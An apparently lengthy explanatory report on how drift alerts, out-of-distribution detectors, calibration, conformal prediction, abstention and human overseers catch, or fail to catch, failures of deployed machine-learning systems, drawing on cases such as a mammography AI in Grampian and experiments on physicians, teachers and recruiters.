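The method needs correct answers, though they can arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces them with estimates of the model's error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Their own method combines a second model's answers for many cases with true answers for a few. Suppose the second model's answers imply that the monitored model has an error rate of 8% across 5,000 scans. On 100 scans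 with known diagnoses, the second model's answers imply 7%, but the real rate is 11%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (11% − 7%) = 12%. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the second model is inaccurate.

Other recent work deals with the reference data. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how many sequential tests add each new case to their reference sample, so that after a change the new kind of data gradually comes to look normal. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference sample fixed and adjust the odds of each bet to allow for the sample's repeated use. They also show that a test for whether values have generally risen or fallen can miss a change in which values spread out equally in both directions, such as when some scans become brighter and others darker, so they run a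 second test for changes in spread. They prove that the size of the reference sample limits what any method can detect if it makes no assumptions about the shape of the data. A provider that supplies a small sample therefore limits what the overseer can detect with such a method.

Not every sequential monitor has a proven limit on false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found few false alarms in tests on unchanged data, but does not prove a limit for longer periods. A provider that advertises a false alarm rate should say whether it proved or only measured the rate, and over what period.

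### Does accuracy fall when the data drift?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detectors on small images of digits and objects, to which artificial changes were made, such as adding noise, rotating images and removing some images of one digit. The best method applied KS tests with a Bonferroni correction to an image classifier's output probabilities. It detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21% from 100 images and 67% from 10,000.

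Drift tests can flag harmless changes. In one study, a model was trained on photographs of objects from one set of angles and tested on photographs from another. The tests detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. They even flagged the standard division of a famous collection of handwritten digits into training and test images, because the sixes slanted slightly differently.

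Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after Covid-19 arrived. A drift detector that used both the images and the model's outputs picked up the first wave, with some delay, but the model's average performance on the 14 findings it was built to predict barely changed. Performance on one finding could still have declined without changing the average much. When Kore and colleagues varied which hospital site the images came from, results for individual findings shifted more than the averages.

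The detector's sensitivity also depended on who the new patients were. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. It detected a 40% increase in the share of men with 4,000 images in each sample, but never raised an alarm with 500. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an alarm need not mean harm. The researchers applied 30 changes, such as blur and lower contrast, to images for two chest X-ray models. A monitor of the models' internal representations (the numbers from which a model calculates its final answer) raised alarms in 97% of tests, while a monitor of the outputs did so in 52%.

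They then changed the internal numbers in six ways that left every output the same. The internal monitor raised an alarm all six times and the output monitor never did. With two other models, they deliberately shifted the outputs. The output monitor caught all four of the larger shifts, while the internal monitor caught none.

Output monitors better predicted how much the accuracy of the models' probabilities would worsen. Internal monitors ranked best for predicting how much worse the models would become at telling ill patients from healthy ones, but that ranking came from a later exploratory analysis. The two original models performed poorly on the new images even before the changes, and the changes were artificial, so the exact percentages may not apply in hospitals. Whatever the percentages, detecting a change is different from detecting harm, because a change that leaves every output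 the same cannot make anyone's result worse.

### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Between 2016 and 2019, the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, used five mammography machines of the same model. Researchers later ran Mia, a commercial AI reader made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on images from 55,916 screenings. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score reaches a threshold.

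Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, compared with the 5.0% the service actually recalled. Kheiron had not evaluated Mia on this model of machine, so it used some of the local data to set a new threshold.

With the new threshold, the researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, on different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to the machine's own software, while Mia itself had not changed. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrades and 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Nobody had upgraded the fifth machine during the study.

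Kheiron then set separate thresholds for the old and new machine software. Together, these thresholds reduced the recall rate to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

The work was retrospective, so it caused no unnecessary recalls. In live use, a chart of Mia's recalls for each machine would have shown the problem within a month or so, without the need for any data on cancer diagnoses. A single chart for the whole service would have shown a more gradual rise, because the upgrades happened at different times. The human readers' recall rate stayed roughly within its usual range, so radiologists who looked only at the images might have had no reason to suspect a fault.

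*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, as in Grampian, a shift in the data made it necessary to recalibrate the threshold in a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites.

### Why people ignore alerts

If the bank monitoring 40 features gets false alarms on 83 days and a real alarm on one, an employee who ignores every alert will be right on about 99% of those days.

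Engineers who run machine learning systems described something similar in interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). One said that people were "getting bombed with these alerts", and another estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Some teams silenced their alerts, which could have hidden real drops in performance. In an earlier survey described in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners complained about unreliable drift detection and asked for meaningful alerts that did not overload them.

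These are engineers' accounts, and they don't measure how many real faults the engineers missed. A radiologist or loan officer would probably find a bare statistical alert even harder to use, because they aren't trained to interpret one. Forty daily tests with no way to prioritise them would therefore hardly allow effective oversight.

There is little evidence about which monitoring tools work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. Software did most of the detection, but people still did much of the investigating and responding.

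### What an overseer needs beside an alert

An alert that reads "Drift detected, *p* < 0.01" gives an overseer almost nothing to act on. For an upgrade like the ones in Grampian, a useful alert might read:

> Since 3 March, the AI has recalled 30% of women screened on machine 2, up from 11%. Its recall rate on the other machines has not changed. An engineer upgraded machine 2's software on 2 March. The radiologists' recall rate is steady, so most of the extra recalls are probably false alarms. Radiologists should read images from machine 2 without the AI until the provider supplies a new threshold.

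This alert gives the size of the change in recalls, which a radiologist can judge. A *p*-value would not show that size on its own, because it also depends on the amount of data.

Monitoring software can suggest a likely cause only if it has results for each machine and a record of upgrades. The hospital usually holds that record, so the provider should specify in the instructions for use which changes to log. The timing of an upgrade doesn't prove that it caused the drift, but it was strong evidence in Grampian because the same jump occurred on four machines at four different times.

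Expected harm is the hardest part to estimate. Badea and colleagues suggest that a change in a model's internal representations may justify checking the equipment and data, while an alarm designed to detect harm supports human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version. A harm estimate can also determine whether the deployer is legally required to suspend the system. A drift alert alone will often not be enough to require suspension, but a tripled recall rate with no known cause could be.

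When nobody can estimate the harm, the next step is to get correct answers for some of the cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this required labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample. A hospital would need to label more, because so few of its scans show a tumour.

The next step also depends on who receives the alert. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over time and can recalibrate or retrain the system. A radiologist can set aside the AI's results for one machine but cannot change the AI's threshold, so the alert should also go to the hospital's safety officer and the provider.

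## How can a system flag a case it was not built for?

Drift affects a whole population of cases, but a system can also fail on a single unusual case when the others are normal. An out-of-distribution alert warns the overseer that a particular scan or loan application is unlike those the provider used to train and test the system. Software flags single cases for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

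### Three things an alert can mean

A case can fail to meet the input specifications in the instructions for use, or it can differ from the training data. The model's output may also be uncertain, meaning that it gives similar probabilities to several answers. Suppose a provider sells software for finding lung tumours on adults' CT scans, and a hospital scans three patients.

| Patient | Meets the specifications? | Resembles the training data? | Is the model sure? |
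| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tall 16-year-old whose scan looks like an adult's | No | Yes | Yes |
| An adult with a new type of metal implant | Yes | No | Yes |
| An adult with a faint shadow that could be a tumour or a scar | Yes | Yes | No |

The radiologist should set aside the result for the teenager, because the provider has not tested the software on anyone that young. For the scan with the implant, the radiologist should check whether the software has mistaken the metal for something else. The scan with the faint shadow needs a careful reading, but the software is working as it should. If all three scans came with the same "low reliability" warning, the radiologist would have to work out the reason each time.

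### Checking the specifications

A rule check compares the details recorded with a case, such as the patient's age or the scanner settings, with the limits in the specifications. It takes few resources and rarely raises a false alarm if the records are correct. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of chest X-rays that end up among photographs of the retina. A check of the recorded image type could stop most of them.

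A simple rule can flag unfamiliar cases that more sophisticated methods miss. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the survival of cancer patients from CT scans made with one scanner setting, then tested them on scans made with another. In one test, the image slices were 2.5 mm thick instead of 2 mm. Predictions generally got worse. Four common methods for detecting unfamiliar scans had an average area under the curve of 0.41 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Each scan's file recorded the scanner settings, so a one-line rule checking them would have caught every changed scan.

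However, a rule covers only what the provider thought to specify and what the file records. If someone draws on a patient's skin in ink before photographing a mole, no file will record it. To catch such cases, the software has to examine the image itself.

### Scores from the model

Most classifiers calculate a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits *f* into probabilities:

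*p*(answer *k*) = exp(*f*ₖ) ÷ sum over all answers *j* of exp(*f*ⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging a case when the highest probability the model assigns to any class falls below a threshold. This method is called maximum softmax probability and needs no extra training. It separated photographs of everyday objects, like those the model was trained on, from photographs of scenes with an area under the curve of 0.95. For a model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text and tested on blogs, the figure was only 0.61.

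The probabilities can be badly misleading. A model that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained to recognise handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 for "tumour" and 1 for "healthy" give a 98% probability of a tumour. Logits of −1 and −5 give the same probability, even though both answers then have little support.

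The energy score uses the size of the logits as well:

*E* = −log(sum over all answers *j* of exp(*f*ⱼ))

The energy is about −5 for the first pair of logits and +1 for the second. The software flags cases with high energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared the two scores at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score 33%.

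Other detectors use the model's features, the numbers it calculates just before the logits:

1. Run the training cases through the model and record their features.
2. For each class, such as "tumour" or "healthy", calculate the average features, and measure how much cases vary around these averages.
3. Measure how far a new case's features are from the nearest class average.
4. Flag the case if the distance exceeds a threshold.

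The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a difference more weight where the training cases vary little. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 adds (6 ÷ 2)² = 9 to the squared distance. With a standard deviation of 6 it adds only 1. (The full formula also allows for correlations between features.)

An ensemble is a group of networks that the provider trains on the same data from different random starting points. The software averages their probabilities. If five networks give tumour probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 30% and 12%, the average is 67%. A hospital using only the first network would see 99%. An ensemble gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake.

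### Why confidence becomes less reliable

A calibrated model is right as often as its probabilities imply. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers often sort its answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 80% of answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%. The other 20% have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points.

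A provider can reduce this error with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a sample of familiar cases. But that number stays the same when the data change. If a new scanner produces blurred images, accuracy may fall much more than confidence.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect by distorting test images in 16 ways, at five levels of severity. For small photographs of objects, the calibration error in the worst quarter of these tests was at least 29 percentage points for an ordinary network, 18 with temperature scaling and 11 for an ensemble of ten networks. An ensemble of five gave most of the same benefit. Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased, so a provider's calibration figure for familiar cases is weak evidence of calibration on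 unfamiliar ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct answer. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, describes the general procedure. For a guarantee of 90%, the provider of the scan-reading software could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 999 scans with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
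2. Give each scan a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new scan, include every answer with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

A scan with a 97% probability of a tumour gets the set "tumour". A scan with a 60% probability gets "tumour or healthy", and the software can pass it to a radiologist without choosing. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee, with *α* as the tolerated error rate, here 10%:

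P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the sets are then less informative. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new scan must be like one drawn at random from the same pile as the 999. A scan from a new type of machine does not meet this condition, so the guarantee can fail on the very cases the system was not built for. The patient with the unfamiliar implant might get a set containing a single, wrong answer. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), weighted versions can extend the guarantee to any distribution, but only if someone can calculate the weights. A hospital that has just seen its first such implant is unlikely to be able to calculate them.

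The guarantee also holds only on average across all scans. If 100 of 10,000 scans show tumours, a 90% guarantee permits 1,000 wrong sets, which could include the sets for all 100 tumour scans. The provider can avoid this by calibrating on tumour scans separately, but it cannot do the same for every kind of patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that researchers have proved such a guarantee impossible for arbitrary continuous data.

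### How many flags are right?

Even a sensitive detector can raise mostly false flags when out-of-scope cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are out of scope, and a detector flags 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 9,900, it raises 2,075 flags, and fewer than one in twenty is correct.

| Sound cases wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
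| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The false alarm rate therefore matters more here than the last few percentage points of sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% would add only five correct flags, while cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would remove 1,485 false alarms.

Published tests can hide this problem because they often use about as many unfamiliar cases as familiar ones. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector tested on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, including X-rays and ordinary photographs. The detector wrongly flagged one brain scan, or 2%. At that rate, if 1% of a hospital's images were out of scope, only about a third of the flags would be correct. With only 50 brain scans tested, the actual false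 alarm rate could also be as high as about 10%. The test was also easy because it included no damaged brain scans or CT scans of the brain, which the paper lists as future work.

The area under the curve does not depend on how common out-of-scope cases are, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many false flags to expect. A provider would help overseers more by stating how many false flags to expect per 1,000 ordinary cases at the threshold it has set.

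### Is reliable detection possible?

A detector has to recognise cases that its developer may never have seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to do this. Part of the difficulty is that the same training data are compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar case. Two hospitals might supply identical training scans, but later one might receive children's scans and the other scans of a rare disease that looks almost like healthy tissue. The best detector would be different for each hospital, and the developer could not tell from the training scans which one each hospital needs.

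Fang also finds that the conditions for impossibility may not hold in some practical settings, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) get more positive results by using a weaker definition of learning, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem. So the theory rules out a detector that works everywhere, but a provider can still build one for a narrower setting.

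The overseer wants to know whether a case comes from somewhere other than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that softmax and energy scores instead measure how sure the model is of its answer, and that feature distances measure whether the case looks unusual in terms of features the model learned for another purpose. For example, a model that has learned only to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not need features that separate cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues showed such a model pictures of dogs, feature distance barely beat guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.54.

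They argue that the usual remedies don't solve the problem. With more training data, the networks in an ensemble agree more, even about unfamiliar cases. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the cases that later arrive. Larger models do better, but the largest they tested still could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

Later work has qualified the criticism. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models to see whether they could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified. Softmax-type methods did much worse on this test, as Li and colleagues would predict, but two methods that use richer features barely declined. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this error raised the area under the curve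 from 0.33 to 0.91. This suggests that some poor results elsewhere reflect bad benchmarks, though this benchmark was not one of Li and colleagues' own tests.

The most useful evidence for high-risk systems comes from Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. They altered recordings of the brain's electrical activity in ways that can happen in a hospital, such as changing the sampling rate or swapping channels. Detectors based on the diagnostic model's outputs did little better than guessing. The best detector used a separate generative model, which learns what normal recordings look like without learning any diagnosis. For the smallest change in sampling rate, its area under the curve was 0.95, compared with 0.52 for softmax. Li and colleagues are also sceptical of generative models, so this result supports only half of their argument.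 Bomatter and Gouk had helped to develop the best detector. Its area under the curve was also only 0.60 on recordings with slightly too much low-frequency content removed.

### Results on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. The detectors monitored models that classified cells, surgical instruments and brain scans. On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, the average area under the curve was 0.53 for softmax, 0.49 for energy and 0.79 for Mahalanobis distance. Methods that did well on everyday photographs often did badly on the medical images.

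A model can be more confident in cases it was not built for than in familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to recognise instruments in human gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in familiar images and 94% for robotic instruments in operations on pigs. A hospital that checked only low-confidence answers would have tended to check the familiar images and miss the unfamiliar ones.

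The best method combined Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network and scored 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead. The method mostly recognised differences in equipment and image style, and did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution. It had also used examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows how such tuning can inflate results. Across a series of tuned detectors, scores rose on the kinds of unfamiliar data used for tuning but not on a dataset new to the detectors. A provider should therefore test its detector on types of unfamiliar case not used for tuning.

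Detectors can miss anomalies that an overseer would expect them to catch. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, X-rays and industrial images. Most were worse at finding marks that looked unlike the part of the image that mattered to the model. For example, with a model that classifies skin lesions, one detector, Mahalanobis distance, had a 31.5% higher area under the curve for red ink marks, which resemble the lesions in colour, than for black ones. A dermatologist would notice a black line at once and might assume that the software had allowed for it.

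### When abstaining beats warning

When software flags a case, it can show its answer with a warning, or it can abstain, which means withholding the answer and leaving the case to a person. Bomatter and Gouk tested abstention on a model that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. The last two columns below are for a set in which they changed the sampling rate of half the recordings.

| When the model abstains | Familiar recordings answered | Accuracy | Mixed recordings answered | Accuracy |
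| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| When the recording is unfamiliar | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| When the model is unsure | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| In either case | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Abstaining when the model was unsure helped with difficult but familiar recordings and gave little protection against errors on altered ones, so a system may need both kinds of check. The model's accuracy on the altered recordings works out to only about 54.5%, close to a coin toss. An answer that unreliable is worth withholding rather than showing with a warning, because it could still influence a doctor who sees it.

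For less extreme cases, the decision depends on costs. Ignoring any value in a doubtful answer, abstaining is worthwhile when:

chance of a wrong answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of having a person decide

If a wrong loan decision costs €500 on average and an employee's review costs €25, the bank's model should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 5%. This calculation requires calibrated probabilities, so it works better for cases where the model's confidence is low than for cases unlike the training data.

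Abstaining also makes sense when a rule check fails, because the provider has made no claim about how the system performs on such a case. It makes less sense when most of the detector's flags are false. With the detector that wrongly flags 20% of sound cases, abstaining would send people 1,980 ordinary cases along with 95 unusual ones. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway could handle that many, but a bank that had automated its lending probably could not. A warning is also better than abstaining when nobody can take over in time and the system's answer is still better than none.

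The overseer must be able to see that the system has abstained. Sepsis software displays an alert only when it suspects sepsis, so a nurse could mistake a withheld result for a finding that sepsis is unlikely. When the software abstains, it should display "no result for this patient".

Abstaining can be unfair, because unusual cases often come from people in minority groups. If a bank's model abstains on every unfamiliar application, recent immigrants might wait a week for a decision that others get in a minute. The bank can count abstentions by group and ask the provider to collect more data on any group whose applications the model often refers to staff.

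## Can people notice failures that no alert has flagged?

Drift alerts and out-of-distribution detectors miss some faults, and the resulting wrong outputs go undetected unless a person notices them unaided. In experiments, people have caught some wrong outputs, but most did not realise that a system had got worse. Someone who handles one case at a time also has almost no way to see that a system treats one group worse than another.

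### Telling right from wrong, and deciding to object

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the task with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people recognise faint signals such as a quiet tone. The theory distinguishes how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence of an error they need before they object, which is called their threshold. Langer and colleagues call the first sensitivity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it discriminability, which avoids confusion with the other meaning of sensitivity, the share of faults caught.

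Discriminability, written *d′*, depends on two rates that a tester can measure:

*d′* = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If a loan officer checking a credit model's decisions objects to 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, then *d′* = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. An officer who guessed would object equally often to right and wrong decisions and score 0.

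The officer can move the threshold without getting better or worse at recognising errors. The table shows what an officer with a *d′* of 1.8 would do with 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong. Like the formula, it assumes that the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two normal curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Wrong decisions uncaught | Right decisions questioned |
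| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 40% | 6 | 20 |
| 3.5% | 50% | 5 | 35 |
| 10% | 70% | 3 | 99 |
| 20% | 83% | 2 | 198 |

The officer leaves three wrong decisions uncaught at 70% sensitivity and five at 50%. The remedy depends on the cause. Officers who cannot recognise errors need better information or training, while those who recognise errors but let them pass may need more time, more authority or a clearer rule about when to object.

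### Rare faults

An officer with a 10% false alarm rate raises 106 objections and is right about only seven of them. Anyone who is wrong that often will probably start to demand stronger evidence, and doing so may even be sensible. Objecting pays once the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one:

*β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a miss)

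Suppose missing an error is 20 times as bad as objecting needlessly. If one decision in ten is wrong, *β* is 0.45, and the best threshold for this officer catches 91% of the errors. If one in a hundred is wrong, *β* is 4.95, and the best threshold catches 51%. The officer is equally able and attentive in both situations. A bank that tests its officers on cases in which a tenth of the decisions are wrong could therefore greatly overestimate the share of errors they will catch at work, if errors are rarer there.

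*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a short financial report drafted by AI. If each line takes 3 minutes to check and a missed error loses 10 hours, checking every line saves time only when the error rate exceeds 4.5% (27 minutes of checking ÷ 600 minutes lost). In the paper's experiment, an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate checked more as the rate rose. This result is not evidence of how people behave, but the arithmetic applies to anyone whose checking takes time.

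### Long watching

In 1948 Mackworth published laboratory studies in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Since the early 1960s, researchers have explained the decline in two ways. Watchers may become less able to tell targets from everything else, or they may need stronger evidence before they report one.

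*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that counting missed targets cannot show which explanation is right, because either change raises the count. Researchers also need the false alarm rate, and many standard tasks produce too few false alarms to measure it well. Suppose the loan officer's sensitivity falls from 70% in the morning to 50% in the afternoon. If the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 3.5%, *d′* is still 1.8 and the officer has only become more reluctant to object. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, *d′* has dropped to 1.3. A rest break seems more likely to help in the second case.

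The signals in these studies vanished, so the task was more like watching a control room than reading scans, which a radiologist can look at again. The chance to look again doesn't help a radiologist who sees no reason to, or an officer who has 200 applications to clear by evening.

### When a reliable system starts to fail

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether professionals notice a failing system. In the study, 48 participants, all physicians or final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They first learned that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its advice was then correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none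 of the last ten.

The physicians' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

All of the system's advice in the last block was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, a physician who reversed it every time would have got every recording right, but the physicians accepted it 42% of the time. They corrected many errors, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than physicians working without its advice. In the first block, when the system was still good, they were less accurate than the system, so they must have overruled some correct advice.

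Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system. Half the physicians gave a first answer before they saw the AI's. Those first answers stayed equally accurate throughout, but the physicians' confidence in them fell, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Article 13 requires providers to declare this kind of accuracy figure. Even if the figure is correct when the system is sold, it can make a later fault harder to notice unless the overseer also sees current results.

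The decline was much faster than most real declines, which should have made it easier to notice. But ten recordings per block gave the physicians little evidence, and nobody had told them to watch for a malfunction. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they could not separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the bad advice.

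The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked, so hurry does not explain the result. Schlicker and colleagues expect time pressure, fatigue and competing demands to make detection harder in a real clinic, but their experiment did not test this. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. In signal detection terms, such targets give staff more to lose by objecting and so raise their threshold for doing so.

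### A view of one's own

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that an overseer needs a way to judge cases that does not depend on the system. They warn that people who work with a system for a long time can adopt its way of assessing cases, even when they overrule it. They also see a conflict when the same person both uses and oversees the system. For example, a radiologist who needs the software to get through the day's scans is poorly placed to question it.

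Schlicker and colleagues had half of their physicians judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, and it did not help. In the last block, those physicians' final answers were right for 52% of the recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice at the start. Forming an independent view was evidently not enough, because many of them gave it up.

People can stay close to a wrong answer even when they have everything they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half that an AI had.

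When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague set a new mark that was on average 1.4 points from the fair one. The gap was an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%, larger for teachers who thought the 5 came from an AI. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. Each teacher marked only one exercise, and the only incentive was a small charitable donation, so teachers might take more care with their own pupils. Still, the result is worrying for credit and recruitment, where someone can be refused a loan or a job because of a wrongly harsh output.

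Overseers may also lose the skill to judge a case because the system does most of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), cited by Gaube and colleagues, reported a risk that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies (bowel examinations). Their study was observational, so it cannot rule out every other cause. Skill also does not guarantee detection, since experienced physicians did no better than beginners in the heart-sound experiment.

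### Following a biased system

In a hiring experiment, biased AI advice led people to make choices they would not have made on their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with the help of simulated AI systems. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, considered for 16 jobs. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a racially biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

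Professionals did not do much better in a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

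The participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. The researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected the grade, so they had little left to detect. Their threshold therefore explains the result better than their discriminability. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to accept a biased prediction they thought was accurate. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

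By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters reduced the gender bias in an AI's recommendations. It scored how fairly men and women were represented among the candidates whom recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, compared with 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them and 0.813 when recruiters searched without AI. The highest scores came from searches that recruiters made after looking at the AI's list. But these results do not show that the recruiters noticed the bias. They may simply have had different preferences from the AI's, and recruiters with worse preferences could have increased the bias.

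### Faults that no single case reveals

Some errors are visible in a single case. A radiologist can see a tumour that the software has missed, and a loan officer can see that the model has recorded a teacher's salary as zero. But in the experiment with equally qualified candidates, no single choice was wrong, and the fault was only in the pattern across many choices.

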